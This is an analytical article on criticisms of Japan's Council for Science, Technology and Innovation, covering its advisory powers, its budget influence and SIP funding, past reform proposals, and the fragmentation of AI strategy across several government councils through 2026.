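# Criticisms of Japan's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation as a command tower for science policy

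## What the council is and what "command tower" means

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI) advises Japan's prime minister and cabinet on national science policy. The prime minister chairs the council, which is part of the Cabinet Office, one of two central bodies that serve the prime minister. The government created it in January 2001 as the Council for Science and Technology Policy (CSTP) and renamed it in May 2014. The council deliberates on the five-year national science plan (the Basic Plan) and a yearly strategy for carrying it out, and it steers some of the Cabinet Office's research money.

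Officials call CSTI the *shireitō*, or "command tower", of science policy, meaning a body that sets direction across ministries. Critics reply that it controls very little. Much of the dispute depends on the council's legal powers and on how research money moves through the government.

### Members and staff

Under the Cabinet Office Establishment Act (*内閣府設置法*, 1999), CSTI has a chair and at most fourteen members. The members include the chief cabinet secretary, the minister for science and technology policy, other ministers the prime minister picks, and outside experts. At least half of the members must be outside experts. The prime minister appoints the experts to renewable three-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

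As of 1 October 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae sat on CSTI with six ministers and seven experts, according to the Cabinet Office's *Members of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation* (2026). The ministers include the finance minister and the heads of the ministries of education and science (MEXT), of economy and industry (METI), and of internal affairs and communications (MIC). The council's members therefore include the heads of ministries whose policies it has to coordinate, as well as the head of the ministry that trims their budgets. Four of the experts come from universities and research institutes, and three from the boards of large companies. Only one of the seven, Miyazono Kohei, formerly of the research institute RIKEN, works for the council full time.

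The full council's meetings are short. On 10 July 2026 it approved its yearly strategy in 19 minutes, according to its minutes, *第８５回総合科学技術・イノベーション会議議事概要* (2026), and the finance and industry ministers sent deputies. Shiraishi Takashi (2013), in *Science and Technology Policy*, treated the time a prime minister gives the council as a concrete sign of how much science policy matters to the government. He complained of 20-minute meetings under earlier cabinets, when an hour was the expected length. The 2026 meeting looks poor by that measure, but the measure is rough because the science minister and the experts also meet separately to settle important business quickly, as shown in MEXT's chart of who does what in science administration, *我が国の科学技術行政体制* (2025).

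A secretariat in the Cabinet Office supports the council. Shiraishi put its staff at about 130 people in 2013, fewer than at the comparable body in South Korea. The present secretariat dates from 2021. Isogai Keisuke explains in *第6期基本計画と大学* (2021) that its job includes coordinating CSTI with neighbouring headquarters, such as those for space and intellectual property. Many of its staff are seconded officials, civil servants whom ministries lend to the Cabinet Office and later take back. In *「司令塔機能強化」のデジャ・ヴュ* (2015), the public-administration scholar Murakami Yuichi calls the secretariat a mixed body of staff from different ministries.

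### What the council may do, and who decides the rest

Article 26 of the Act lists the council's tasks, and nearly all of them are forms of advice:

- When the prime minister asks, it investigates and deliberates on basic policy for science and technology, and on the conditions for turning research results into innovation.
- When the prime minister or another minister concerned asks, it deliberates on guidelines for allocating budgets, people and other resources.
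- It evaluates large-scale research projects and others of national importance. No minister has to ask first.
- It gives ministers its opinion on the policy matters above.

The Cabinet Office's *総合科学技術・イノベーション会議について* (2016), an outline of the council, adds that CSTI may offer such opinions unasked. Article 35 lets it request documents and explanations from the heads of government agencies. None of these articles allows it to order a ministry to start or stop a programme, veto a budget request, or withhold money. The outline places the council "one step above" the ministries, but this describes its vantage point and gives it no right to issue orders. Murakami records that in 2013 the business federation Keidanren asked for the council also to have the power to make formal recommendations to other ministries, which only the science minister held at the time.

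The way the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2026 was adopted shows that the council's role is advisory. On 10 July 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi sent a letter to herself as the council's chair, asking for the council's advice on the strategy (Cabinet Office, *諮問第54号「統合イノベーション戦略2026について」*, 2026). The council adopted the strategy as its reply the same day. The strategy became government policy only when the cabinet adopted it on 14 July, the date given in the Cabinet Office's *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026). The cabinet had adopted the seventh Basic Plan, for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, in the same way in March.

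Programmes belong to the ministries. In Shiraishi's account, a single division inside a ministry drafts a measure, requests the money for it and then spends it. The Finance Ministry assesses the requests, the cabinet approves a draft budget, and the Diet votes on it. Shiraishi saw real merit in giving one division this role, because its officials know the researchers and companies in their field and seldom make large mistakes. But they are bad at pursuing goals that cross several divisions, let alone several ministries, a habit known in Japanese as *tatewari* (ministry silos).

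The table shows where most of the money goes, based on the draft budget for fiscal 2026 (April 2026 to March 2027) in the Cabinet Office's *科学技術関係予算 令和８年度当初予算案* (2026).

| Body | What it runs in research | Science budget (¥ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEXT | Universities, research grants, basic research, RIKEN, the space agency JAXA | 2,063.9 | 32.6% |
| METI | Industrial technology, including AI models and semiconductors | 1,982.7 | 31.3% |
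| MIC | Communications: optical and wireless networks, quantum, cybersecurity | 115.7 | 1.8% |
| Cabinet Office | Cross-ministry programmes, including the one CSTI steers | 113.7 | 1.8% |
| All others | Defence (776.2), infrastructure, farming, health and more | 2,057.2 | 32.5% |
| Total | | 6,333.2 | 100% |

### From a coordinating committee to a "command tower"

Japan has built a body of this kind several times, which is why Murakami put déjà vu in his title. In 1948 the government set up the Scientific Technical Administration Committee to coordinate the ministries' science work. The prime minister chaired it, and its 26 members were the administrative heads of the ministries and scholars nominated by the Science Council of Japan, the national academy. Politicians and industrialists soon decided that it only deliberated, and pressed for something stronger.

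Japan set up the Science and Technology Agency in 1956. One of its tasks was to coordinate the policy other ministries followed in drawing up their research budget estimates, but its remit excluded university research. Maeda Masao, a politician who had campaigned for the agency, later recalled that nuclear budgets had been fairly easy to bring together, while the rest of the science budget had been extremely hard to coordinate. In 2001 the agency merged into the education ministry (MEXT), and part of its role passed to the new Council for Science and Technology Policy (CSTP).

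The 2014 law, which followed years of lobbying by business groups, turned CSTP into CSTI and added innovation to its subjects. It also moved two tasks from MEXT to the Cabinet Office: drawing up and promoting the Basic Plan, and coordinating the policy for ministries' spending estimates on science. The Cabinet Office's secretariat serves the council, but neither transfer gave the council itself a right to decide. On paper, the work on estimates closely resembles a power that the agency of 1956 had held and struggled to use.

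Murakami distinguishes comprehensive coordination (*sōgō chōsei*) from a command tower, two ideas that people debating CSTI tend to conflate. Comprehensive coordination means adjusting policies between the departments concerned and building agreement among them. A command tower takes the initiative, using legal authority and money, with political leadership behind it, and acts faster and more strategically than negotiation allows. The two can coexist in one body. Murakami holds that the bodies of 1948 and 1956 stressed coordination, that talk of a "command tower" began with CSTP, and that the 2014 transfer made it institutionally possible for CSTI to do more than coordinate. He presents the wider shift from coordination to command as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

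His distinction is more useful than his verdict on 2014. CSTI gained little authority that year, since the power over estimates is a power to coordinate, and the government had been calling the council a command tower since the Basic Plan for 2001 to 2005. The money did change, and Isogai explains how by comparing the council to a sumo referee. Until then, it had marked out the ring while the ministries brought in their proposals and competed. From 2014, with a large research budget in the Cabinet Office, the council began to compete too.

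Shiraishi argued that top-down policy is more strategically coherent but carries more risk, and that a government has to choose one of the two approaches and then compensate for that approach's weaknesses.

### One programme through one budget year

MEXT's spending on AI-driven research, part of a programme to build AI into scientific work, illustrates the steps from guideline to funding. On 6 June 2025 the cabinet adopted the council's annual strategy, the Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略2025* (2025), which serves as the guideline before ministries file their budget requests at the end of August. In its request document, *「AI for Science」による科学研究の革新* (2025), MEXT then asked for ¥31.7 billion for AI-driven research in fiscal 2026, compared with ¥17.7 billion the year before.

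After its autumn assessment, the Finance Ministry left MEXT's general-account spending on promoting science almost unchanged at ¥895.2 billion, a rise of 0.1%, as the Ministry of Finance's *令和８年度文教・科学技術予算のポイント* (2025) shows. The draft budget that the cabinet approved in December gave AI-driven research ¥18.0 billion, an increase of ¥0.3 billion on the year before, when MEXT had asked for an increase of ¥14 billion. The same line also received ¥49.0 billion from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, according to the January version of MEXT's *「AI for Science」による科学研究の革新* (2026). Researchers therefore ended up with over twice the sum requested, but most of it was supplementary funding that the ministry cannot count on having again the next year.

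CSTI can affect the budget process mainly at its start. It shapes the wording of the Basic Plan and the yearly strategy, which ministries can cite in their budget requests. The Cabinet Office also coordinates the policy for estimates before ministries submit those requests. From September, the Finance Ministry and the cabinet make the decisions. The prime minister still takes part, but as head of the government rather than through the council.

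The fiscal 2026 totals suggest the same thing. By the Cabinet Office's count, the science budget grew by ¥1,278.6 billion, or 25%. METI received ¥981.5 billion of the increase, the Defence Ministry ¥282.9 billion, and MEXT ¥5.5 billion. Most of METI's gain was for AI and semiconductors, where funding rose from ¥332.8 billion to ¥1,239.0 billion under a separate government framework for those industries, according to the budget summary *令和８年度 経済産業省関係予算のポイント（概要）*. A coordinator of science policy would presumably want a say in the year's largest shift, but these budget papers show no sign that CSTI had one.

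The current budget cycle is a better test, because the council's strategy, the prime minister's statement and a ministry's request all match. The strategy of July 2026 called for a large increase in KAKENHI, the competitive grants that fund researchers' own ideas in every field. At the council's meeting, Takaichi said that her cabinet would aim to double research funding in real terms, starting with the requests for fiscal 2027. In August, MEXT requested ¥455.2 billion for KAKENHI, up from ¥247.9 billion (*科研費による知の基盤強化*, 2026). MEXT may have been obeying a command, but it may just as easily have wanted the increase already and gained the prime minister's backing, since the education minister listed the same increase among his ministry's plans at the same meeting. As of early December 2026, the Finance Ministry had not yet given its assessment.

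### SIP, the money CSTI steers

The Cabinet Office has held the budget for the Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP) since 2014, under a basic policy that CSTI decided. Each year SIP's Governing Board chooses the themes, sets their budgets, and names a programme director for each from a university, a company or a research institute. For fiscal 2026 it divided ¥30.4 billion among 13 themes, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）の実施方針* (2026). Marine security received the most, ¥7.0 billion, and a project on new ways of learning and working the least, ¥1.0 billion. Quantum technology received ¥3.1 billion. The board also kept ¥0.7 billion in reserve for needs that might arise during the year, and in June it used part of this to improve data exchange between themes, according to the Cabinet Office's *SIP事務局運営経費の追加予算配分について* (2026).

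This is command in Murakami's sense, because nobody has to persuade a ministry first. But it covers only how the money is divided. The Cabinet Office still has to request the total every year and take it through the Finance Ministry's assessment, as the ministries do.

SIP's budget for fiscal 2026 is only ¥31.95 billion, about 0.5% of the government's ¥6,333.2 billion for science. The Cabinet Office's companion decision, *令和８年度 戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）の実施方針* (2026), allots a further ¥16.4 billion, carried over from the previous year's supplementary budget, to preparations for mining rare-earth mud from the seabed some 6,000 metres down. SIP shares its fund with health research and with BRIDGE, a smaller programme for bringing results into use. The three together come to ¥59.45 billion, still under 1% of the science budget, according to the itemised list in the Cabinet Office's *科学技術関係予算の判定結果一覧（令和８年度当初予算案）*.

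The Cabinet Office has requested ¥166.0 billion for this fund for fiscal 2027, including ¥100.9 billion for a new item for AI systems specialised in particular fields. Shiraishi recalled in 2013 that every attempt to remake the council had raised the question of whether it should have ¥2 billion, ¥50 billion or even ¥150 billion to allot. The fund is now a little over ¥50 billion, and the request would raise it above the highest of those figures.

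## Authority over ministries and their budgets

The central criticism of CSTI is that ministries hold the research money and run the programmes while the council can only advise them, so each ministry keeps planning within its own field. The budget figures for fiscal 2026 support the claim that ministries control the money and programmes, but the rest of the argument needs more evidence. The council's advice might carry considerable weight because the prime minister chairs it, and ministries might cooperate without being ordered to.

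### Overlapping duties and budget ratings

In *科学技術政策の司令塔として総合科学技術会議の抜本改革を*, the Tokyo Foundation (2010), a policy think tank, pointed out that CSTP, as the council was then called, had much the same duties as MEXT. The paper drew on a symposium and interviews with scientists. The law that founded MEXT made the ministry responsible for planning basic science policy, drawing up research plans, and coordinating other agencies' work on science. MEXT also had its own advisory council for the overall promotion of science. The Science and Technology Basic Act did not mention CSTP.

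The overlap affected work on the Basic Plan due to start in 2011. In April 2009 MEXT set up a committee on the plan under Noyori Ryoji, the president of RIKEN. CSTP began its own work on the same plan in September, before the committee reported in December. The Foundation could not tell how the two efforts were related, and it doubted that a plan produced this way could settle arguments over who should get money.

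CSTP had one way to influence the budget. Each year it issued guidelines on allocating resources, then graded ministries' requests S, A, B or C by how well they fitted the guidelines. The Finance Ministry's budget bureau used the grades only as reference material, so a C could not stop a programme. Many scientists also told the Foundation that they found the council's decisions unconvincing.

The Foundation cited the funding of a supercomputer as a warning about opaque decisions. In November 2009, the government reviewed selected spending programmes in public sessions, where reviewers recommended nearly eliminating a request of about ¥27 billion for a next-generation machine. The budget that followed cut only ¥4 billion. Outsiders could not see how the decision had changed, and distrust of the whole process spread.

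The Foundation proposed making CSTP the only drafter of the Basic Plan and conducting the ratings in the open, including how grades affected budgets. It considered CSTP's people its biggest problem. Candidates for the council would set out their records and views beforehand, since some critics regarded a seat as the next post for a former university president. Each member would have three to five staff, or 30 to 50 in all, with scientific training and mostly in their thirties and forties. The Foundation did not ask for an immediate transfer of budget power from the ministries, because this would be hard and the attempt could stall the other reforms. It noted that the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy, which is based on the same Act, had become a real command tower when politicians wanted one.

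That suggests measures short of a new law could help. But the supercomputer case counts against the Foundation's remedy. The reviewers reached their verdict in public, yet it did not decide the budget. Publishing the ratings would have made it obvious when the Finance Ministry ignored them, which might have embarrassed the ministry but would not have stopped it from ignoring them.

The 2014 law removed part of the overlap by moving the Basic Plan to the Cabinet Office, but CSTI and MEXT still duplicate some of the drafting. CSTI's committee started on the seventh plan in December 2024, and MEXT opened its own expert meeting on the "revival of science" in September 2025, according to the timeline in the Cabinet Office's *第7期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画*. The finished plan, the cabinet's *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026), has a chapter on basic research with the same name and a footnote citing the MEXT meeting's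 proposals. MEXT therefore still does much of the thinking about universities and basic research, but it now feeds that work into one plan, which is most of what the Foundation wanted on this point.

### How far advice carries

The council's evaluations of large research projects come closer to testing its influence. According to Ueno (2021), in *CSTIによる「施策の総合的な評価」の開始*, the council evaluated one to three projects a year, each expected to cost the state about ¥30 billion or more in total. It sent its findings to the responsible minister and asked the ministry to reflect them in its plans and budgets.

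Until 2017 a panel of about ten people, roughly half of them specialists in the field, examined each project and sometimes visited the site. Ueno considers this far more careful than the ministries' own reviews. Some panels identified serious problems, and some supported a project and called for more funding. Other findings were cautiously worded, and it was hard to see what ministries did with them. CSTI itself conceded that it tended to give its opinion without following up.

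In July 2017 the council dropped the panels and began evaluating each project in two meetings of a standing committee, with one or two outside specialists. It carried out two evaluations that year and one more in November 2018, on the successor to the K supercomputer. As of September 2021, when Ueno was writing, it had completed no others, partly because the committee had found no new project large enough to need an evaluation in advance. The council could also choose smaller projects of national importance to evaluate, but it never did. In fiscal 2021 it switched to tracking the whole Basic Plan through indicators.

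This record supports the critics, but the council shares the blame with the ministries. It can evaluate projects without being asked, yet it let its use of that power decline, a mistake that a body with more authority could also have made.

The head of the Science and Technology Agency could make formal recommendations to other ministers, a stronger form of advice that seems to have worked in the early 1960s. Murakami records that one head, Ikeda Masanosuke, used this power twice. The education minister responded with a plan for training scientists and engineers, and the National Personnel Authority changed how the state paid its researchers. Two cases drawn from Ikeda's own recollections are weak evidence, but they suggest that a formal recommendation can get a response that an ordinary opinion does not.

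### What reformers asked for and what they got

A panel of ten experts, convened by the science minister in autumn 2011, wanted a power of this kind for the council's successor. Its members included the president of the Science Council of Japan, a vice chairman of Sony and the heads of several research agencies. In their report, *科学技術イノベーション政策推進のための有識者研究会 報告書* (2011), they credited the council with steadily improving the budget process, but they saw a structural problem. The council's job was to deliberate and reply, so it had no authority to make ministries carry out its conclusions.

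The panel proposed replacing the council with a headquarters led by the prime minister, with the science minister as deputy. It wanted the government to consider letting the headquarters ask a ministry to raise or lower a measure's priority, and the ministry would have to explain its response. This falls short of command, because a ministry with a good enough explanation could still refuse. The headquarters would also take over MEXT's coordinating work, but it would hold no money for projects. The government submitted a bill to the Diet in 2012, but the bill lapsed when the session ran out of time.

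Keidanren's demands of January 2013, as Murakami summarises them, went further on budgets. The federation wanted an annual policy for ministries to follow in their budget requests, and it wanted the council to have the power to remove gaps and duplication. It also wanted the council to evaluate how ministries carried out their measures, and wanted the results to affect their budgets. Its other demands were for career officials who specialised in science policy, a think tank directly under the council, and more outside experts on the council, mainly from industry, which would have suited Keidanren's own members.

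The table sets these proposals against the changes that Murakami lists in the 2014 law.

| Proposal | Who made it | What the 2014 law did |
|---|---|---|
| Move work on the Basic Plan out of MEXT | Panel, Keidanren | Moved it to the Cabinet Office |
| Coordinate ministries' spending estimates centrally | Panel, Keidanren | Moved this task from MEXT to the Cabinet Office |
| Allow formal recommendations to ministries | Panel, Keidanren | No such power for the council |
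| Give the council power to make evaluations count in ministries' budgets | Keidanren | No such power |
| Replace the council with a headquarters | Panel | Kept the council under a new name |
| Leave all project money with the ministries | Panel | Did the opposite, with SIP |
| Build up expert analysis for the council | Panel, Keidanren | No provision |

The council therefore lacked the powers that would have put pressure on ministries. Keidanren came closest to asking for real control over ministries' budgets. Neither the Foundation nor the panel asked for a veto, so even if their proposals had been fully adopted, the Finance Ministry and the cabinet would still have made the final decisions.

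### Meetings and seconded officials

A prime minister who takes the council seriously could make up for some of this. Murakami counted the council's full meetings under each prime minister until its name changed in 2014. Some were "circulated" meetings, in which members dealt with the papers without gathering. In the table, the Koizumi row combines Murakami's figures for three cabinets.

| Prime minister | Meetings | Per year | Per year, in person |
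|---|---|---|---|
| Mori (from January 2001) | 5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Koizumi | 54 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Abe (first term) | 10 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Fukuda | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Aso | 8 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Hatoyama | 6 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Kan | 9 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Noda | 7 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Abe (second term, until the change of name) | 13 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Mori's rate means little because it covers less than four months. Murakami links the low figures under Noda to the plan to replace the council, which was being discussed at the time.

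CSTP's numbering ended at 119, and CSTI restarted from one. The meeting of 10 July 2026 was the 85th under the present name, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *総合科学技術・イノベーション会議* (2026), which makes about seven meetings a year since 2014. The 75th took place on 23 December 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's timeline, so the recent rate is about 6.5 a year. These numbers do not separate out circulated meetings, so they are best compared with Murakami's totals. On that comparison, recent prime ministers fall between Noda and Kan in meetings per year, well below Koizumi.

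Prime Minister Koizumi held about ten council meetings a year, which showed interest but did not solve the underlying problem of MEXT keeping duties that overlapped with the council's.

Murakami also suggests that officials seconded to the Cabinet Office may bring their ministries' disputes with them, recreating the silos at a higher level. The various command towers could then become silos themselves. He offers this as a hypothesis for later research and gives no example of a seconded official favouring a home ministry.

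The incentive is still plausible, because these officials depend on their home ministries for their careers. Murakami's history also describes a precedent from 1956, when the Science and Technology Agency opened and other ministries supplied 76 of its 204 posts, 48 of them from the industry ministry. In return, they were reportedly promised one management post for every four or five posts they gave up. The ministries evidently valued places in a coordinating body enough to bargain for them.

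The 2011 panel wanted officials to stay longer in the secretariat, under clear rules about their ties to their home ministries, and young researchers to work beside them. Replacing seconded officials altogether would be harder, because they know how their ministries work and because, as the Tokyo Foundation admitted, Japan had hardly trained anyone for the expert posts the foundation had in mind.

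### Money and evidence of its own

Isogai objects that CSTI, which sets priorities for ministries' programmes, now has its own programmes to look after. These are SIP and ImPACT, a research fund that the Cabinet Office launched in 2013. The 2011 panel had wanted to keep the headquarters out of projects for a similar reason, so that it could manage the field as a whole. Isogai identifies a conflict of interest but doesn't show that it did any harm, as he gives no example of CSTI favouring its own projects.

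The argument for giving the council its own money is that its advice is weak. Even if ministries can ignore its evaluations, the council can pay for work that spans several ministries and that none would request alone. In 2013 Abe asked for a council with unprecedented force in both authority and budget, and the government found the budget easier to provide. For now, the council's Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP) is probably too small to distort the contest between ministries or to change how they spend their own money. The arguments for and against separate funding would both be stronger if the program grew.

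Evidence could give the council another kind of influence. In *科学技術イノベーション政策の司令塔機能とEBPM* (2024), Ueyama Takahiro, then a council member, argued that CSTI needs high-quality evidence to work as the government's central coordinating body, and that its database, e-CSTI, supplies it. The system covers the distribution of the national budget, universities' running costs and competitive grants. Analysts can use it to compare researchers' funding with their papers and patents, and to identify priority areas.

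Collecting evidence through e-CSTI is a reasonable answer to one part of the criticism, because a coordinator that knows less than the ministries about their own spending has to take their word for it. The 2011 panel also thought that ministries would follow a policy thoroughly only if they could see the information behind it. But the Cabinet Office's *令和５年度委託事業「シンクタンク機能育成事業」の概要* describes e-CSTI's evidence as mainly about research, education and fundraising at universities and similar bodies. It is therefore more useful for challenging MEXT than for examining METI's spending on semiconductors and AI. A ministry also keeps its budget even if the data undermine its case.

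### The 2026 Basic Plan and ICETS

Isogai ended his 2021 paper by asking whether the command tower would grow into a separate body or give up its executive work and return to being a referee. The cabinet chose the second course in the seventh Basic Plan (chapter 7, section 3, pages 67 to 68). CSTI is to minimise its role in running programmes and concentrate on planning. It will identify the technologies most important to the country and judge their priority. Ministers from outside the council, such as those for defence and foreign affairs, will be able to take part in its meetings, and the ministries' science advisers will help shape its policies. The cabinet also promised wider use of e-CSTI and stronger analysis.

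Parts of the section are useful. The Defence Ministry is a large funder of research, so a council that never heard from its minister would miss much of the field. But the section gives the council no new power over budget requests and no right to make formal recommendations, so control of the money stays where it was.

The promise to run less is also hard to reconcile with the Cabinet Office's fiscal 2027 budget request, which would nearly triple the fund that includes SIP. The two could be compatible if other agencies managed the projects, but the section does not explain how the change would work.

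Japan now has an institution to support the better analysis that the plan promised. On 17 November 2026 the Cabinet Office announced the founding of the Institute for Critical and Emerging Technology Strategy (ICETS), as Nippon.com reported in *Japan Establishes Think Tank on Advanced Tech* (2026). The chairman of the machinery maker Komatsu heads its board, according to 日本時事新聞's *内閣府の重要技術シンクタンク「ICETS」設立* (2026). The Cabinet Office's plan for the institute, *重要技術戦略研究所（仮称）* (2025), assigned it analysis and policy advice, training specialists, and building networks. Officials expected it to advise on AI and quantum technology, and on which technologies the K Program, a state fund for economic security, should support.

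ICETS may provide expert staff on the scale that the Tokyo Foundation wanted in 2010. The Cabinet Office's 2025 document on the institute's founders sets out plans for more than 100 people by fiscal 2029, including some who also hold other jobs. They will not work directly for the council's members, though. The Cabinet Office's 2023 design called for a body created by statute, but ICETS is an ordinary incorporated association, and 日本時事新聞 found no reason for the choice in the announcement. A steering board of officials, the founding institutions and ICETS itself discusses the institute's main policies.

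ICETS does not change who controls research money either. It will rely on state funds for now and hopes later to receive donations as well as commissions from industry and other ministries. Taking commissions from ministries could make it awkward for the institute to criticise their programmes. The Cabinet Office's *安全・安心に関するシンクタンク機能の基本方針* defers the question of funding research and gives priority to setting up the think tank.

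## AI strategy divided among several councils

CSTI is one of several bodies described as command towers, and critics see their number as a problem in itself. When a new headquarters takes over a subject, CSTI loses part of its field and the various bodies then need coordinating. AI is the clearest example. Between late June and late October 2026, the prime minister or the chief cabinet secretary gave instructions on AI at at least five different councils, none of which was CSTI. When CSTI met on 10 July, Prime Minister Takaichi spoke about research funding, tax relief, start-ups and universities, according to the Prime Minister's Office, and did not mention AI.

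### Too many command towers

In 2014 a single minister, Yamamoto Ichita, was responsible for six command towers, which covered science, space, oceans, information technology, intellectual property and territorial disputes. He brought them together to discuss how they should work, and in August they published their conclusions in the Cabinet Office's *「司令塔連携・調整会議」提言* (2014).

The review recorded a complaint that the Cabinet Office and the Cabinet Secretariat, the two central offices that house such bodies, had taken on so many units since the reorganisation of 2001 that outsiders could not follow their structure and they had become hard to control. The review accepted that both offices had grown too large and needed to be cut back. But the six command towers had conducted the review themselves, and it concluded that all six should stay where they were for the time being.

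They opposed merging the science-related bodies, arguing that a single large body would deliberate more slowly, while separate ones would present each field's view more sharply and bring conflicts into the open. For cooperation, they preferred joint meetings, which the space and ocean bodies already held, along with shared expert members and staff who sat in on each other's panels. These arrangements help when members are willing to agree, but they don't establish who decides when the bodies disagree.

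A formal recommendation to another minister, made through the prime minister, might have served that purpose. The command towers or their ministers had this power, but the review found that none of them had ever used it. It compared the power to an heirloom sword kept in its sheath, which gives ordinary advice more weight by being held in reserve. It also advised using the power before asking for stronger ones. The comparison is generous, since the old Science and Technology Agency got results in the early 1960s by making recommendations.

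The growing number of separate headquarters also narrowed CSTI's remit. Murakami points out that CSTI's 2014 strategy included healthy ageing among its goals but left the coordination to a separate headquarters for health and medicine. CSTI took no position on nuclear power, which METI and two specialised commissions handle. By contrast, the agency set up in 1956 ran nuclear research, and nuclear funding was one of the main reasons for creating it. CSTI can therefore do only as much in energy and medicine as its relations with the responsible bodies allow.

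Murakami also suggests that new command towers keep finding sponsors because they are easier to lobby than ministries. Many people can block a proposal that starts in a ministry's division. A business group has a much better chance if it takes the same proposal straight to a command tower and the prime minister who chairs it. If Murakami is right, the number of such bodies reflects lobbyists' convenience as well as the government's needs.

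Hirasawa, a scholar of science policy, argued more broadly in 2024 and 2025 that strategic policy had moved to headquarters in the Cabinet Secretariat, while CSTI's coordinating role had receded. He conceded that the system for science policy proper has no major problem, which leaves the council's work on universities and basic research largely out of the dispute. The remaining question is who directs technologies that matter to industry, security and daily life as much as to research.

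### Ten years of AI councils

In 2016 three ministries were running separate AI research programmes, MEXT through RIKEN, METI through AIST (an industrial research institute) and MIC through NICT (a communications institute). On Prime Minister Abe's instruction, the government placed an AI Technology Strategy Council over them to produce a common plan, but the ministries kept their programmes and budgets.

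Two years later the government created a council to coordinate the command towers, including CSTI and the headquarters for information technology, intellectual property, health, space and oceans. The looser cooperation preferred in the 2014 review had evidently not been enough. The chief cabinet secretary chaired the new council, which adopted a national AI strategy in 2019.

The spread of generative AI led to another body in 2023, the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts under Matsuo Yutaka, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. In December 2024 the ministries agreed to hold a regular meeting of senior officials, chaired by the science minister, with the digital minister as adviser. The meeting's founding document, the Cabinet Office's *AI 戦略推進関係省庁会議の開催について* (2024), tasked it with exchanging information and working out measures together. Neither body was established by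 statute.

The 2025 AI law (the Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies) set up the AI Strategy Headquarters in the cabinet and made it responsible for drafting a national AI Basic Plan. The prime minister heads it, and all the other ministers are members. Outside experts fill at least half the seats on CSTI, but at the headquarters they advise from a separate panel while the ministers who control the budgets draw up the plan. That ought to make ministries more willing to carry the plan out, though they may also be reluctant to include measures they dislike.

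Officials do the detailed work in an AI Strategy Promotion Council, which the headquarters created in September 2025. According to the Cabinet Office, the minister for AI strategy chairs it, and two senior officials from the office's science secretariat are deputies. Its members come from across the government, including the police, the financial regulator, the Imperial Household Agency and the casino regulator. Few of them have much to do with science policy, which is a fair reason not to leave all of AI strategy to CSTI.

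### Who does what in late 2026

The latest reorganisation began outside both CSTI and the AI headquarters. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi announced at a meeting on regulatory reform on 29 June 2026 that a council on digital reform of government would become the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, and that a team in the Cabinet Secretariat would coordinate the ministries. On 7 July the chief cabinet secretary, Kihara Minoru, added that the new council's secretariat would move to the Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital services. According to the office, he wanted a stronger command tower for spreading AI and digital technology through society.

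The cabinet formally created the council on 20 October and abolished its predecessor, which had met 14 times in under three years. *政府、AI・デジタル改革推進会議を設置*, an article by 春夏冬 (2026), the editor of 日本時事新聞, gives the details. The council first met on 22 October, for 30 minutes.

The table lists it alongside the other main bodies that deal with AI. The Growth Strategy Council is included because it plans public and private investment in 17 strategic fields.

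| Body | Legal basis | Chair | Secretariat | Money | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSTI | Cabinet Office Establishment Act | Prime minister | Cabinet Office science secretariat | Steers SIP | Advises on the science Basic Plan and yearly strategy |
| AI Strategy Headquarters | AI law of 2025 | Prime minister | AI Policy Office, within the same science secretariat | No research fund of its own | Drafts the AI Basic Plan and strategies for particular fields |
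| AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council | Cabinet decision of October 2026 | Chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI and digital reform, jointly | Digital Agency | No research fund of its own | Changes rules, reviews digital infrastructure and speeds up the use of AI |
| Growth Strategy Council | Cabinet decision of 2025 on its parent headquarters | Prime minister | Cabinet Secretariat | The government plans a special account for multi-year support | Sets investment roadmaps and an action plan |

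The AI Strategy Headquarters has kept its main role, and on 10 July, the same day as CSTI's meeting, it settled the draft of the second AI Basic Plan. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi divided the work between two ministers that day. Onoda Kimi, then minister for science and AI strategy, was to lead on "vertical AI", systems built for a particular field, and METI's minister, Akazawa Ryosei, on "physical AI", which controls machines such as robots. The government would also review the AI law and strengthen the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI systems.

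CSTI still sets the general framework for research through the science Basic Plan and the yearly strategy. According to the Cabinet Office, a working group under CSTI's planning committee began considering important fields of technology in July 2025. CSTI therefore still has a say in which technologies the state should favour, but the Growth Strategy Council has its own list of 17 fields for much the same purpose, and the investment roadmaps follow that list.

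AI funding also comes through several channels, and METI has the largest share. If the Finance Ministry grants the Cabinet Office's fiscal 2027 request, the fund that contains SIP will hold far more AI money than before, but this would not give CSTI control over METI's share.

Cabinet Office slides of July 2026 show that the AI Policy Office sits in the Cabinet Office's science and innovation secretariat, which also serves CSTI. This weakens the picture of rival headquarters, because AI has moved away from the council itself more than from the officials who support it. Hirasawa's account fits the growth strategy and the new coordinating team, both in the Cabinet Secretariat, better than it fits the AI headquarters.

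### A robot on the pavement

The goal behind Japan's support for AI robots came from its growth strategy. On 24 June 2026, the Growth Strategy Council and the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy met jointly to discuss roadmaps for 62 products and technologies. The roadmap for physical AI sets a target of ¥10.5 trillion in public and private investment by fiscal 2040, according to the Prime Minister's Office. It also calls for a domestic AI model that developers can adapt to factories, logistics and care work.

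In July, at the AI headquarters, Takaichi assigned Akazawa to carry this out by building the domestic development base and supporting research, mass production and purchases of robots. METI is therefore likely to provide much of the public money. It has to request the money through the Finance Ministry and the cabinet as usual, but this procedure may change. On 1 October, Takaichi told the Growth Strategy Council that the government would set up a separately managed special account so that companies could count on support over several years. According to the Prime Minister's Office, she wanted the policy to start with next year's budget.

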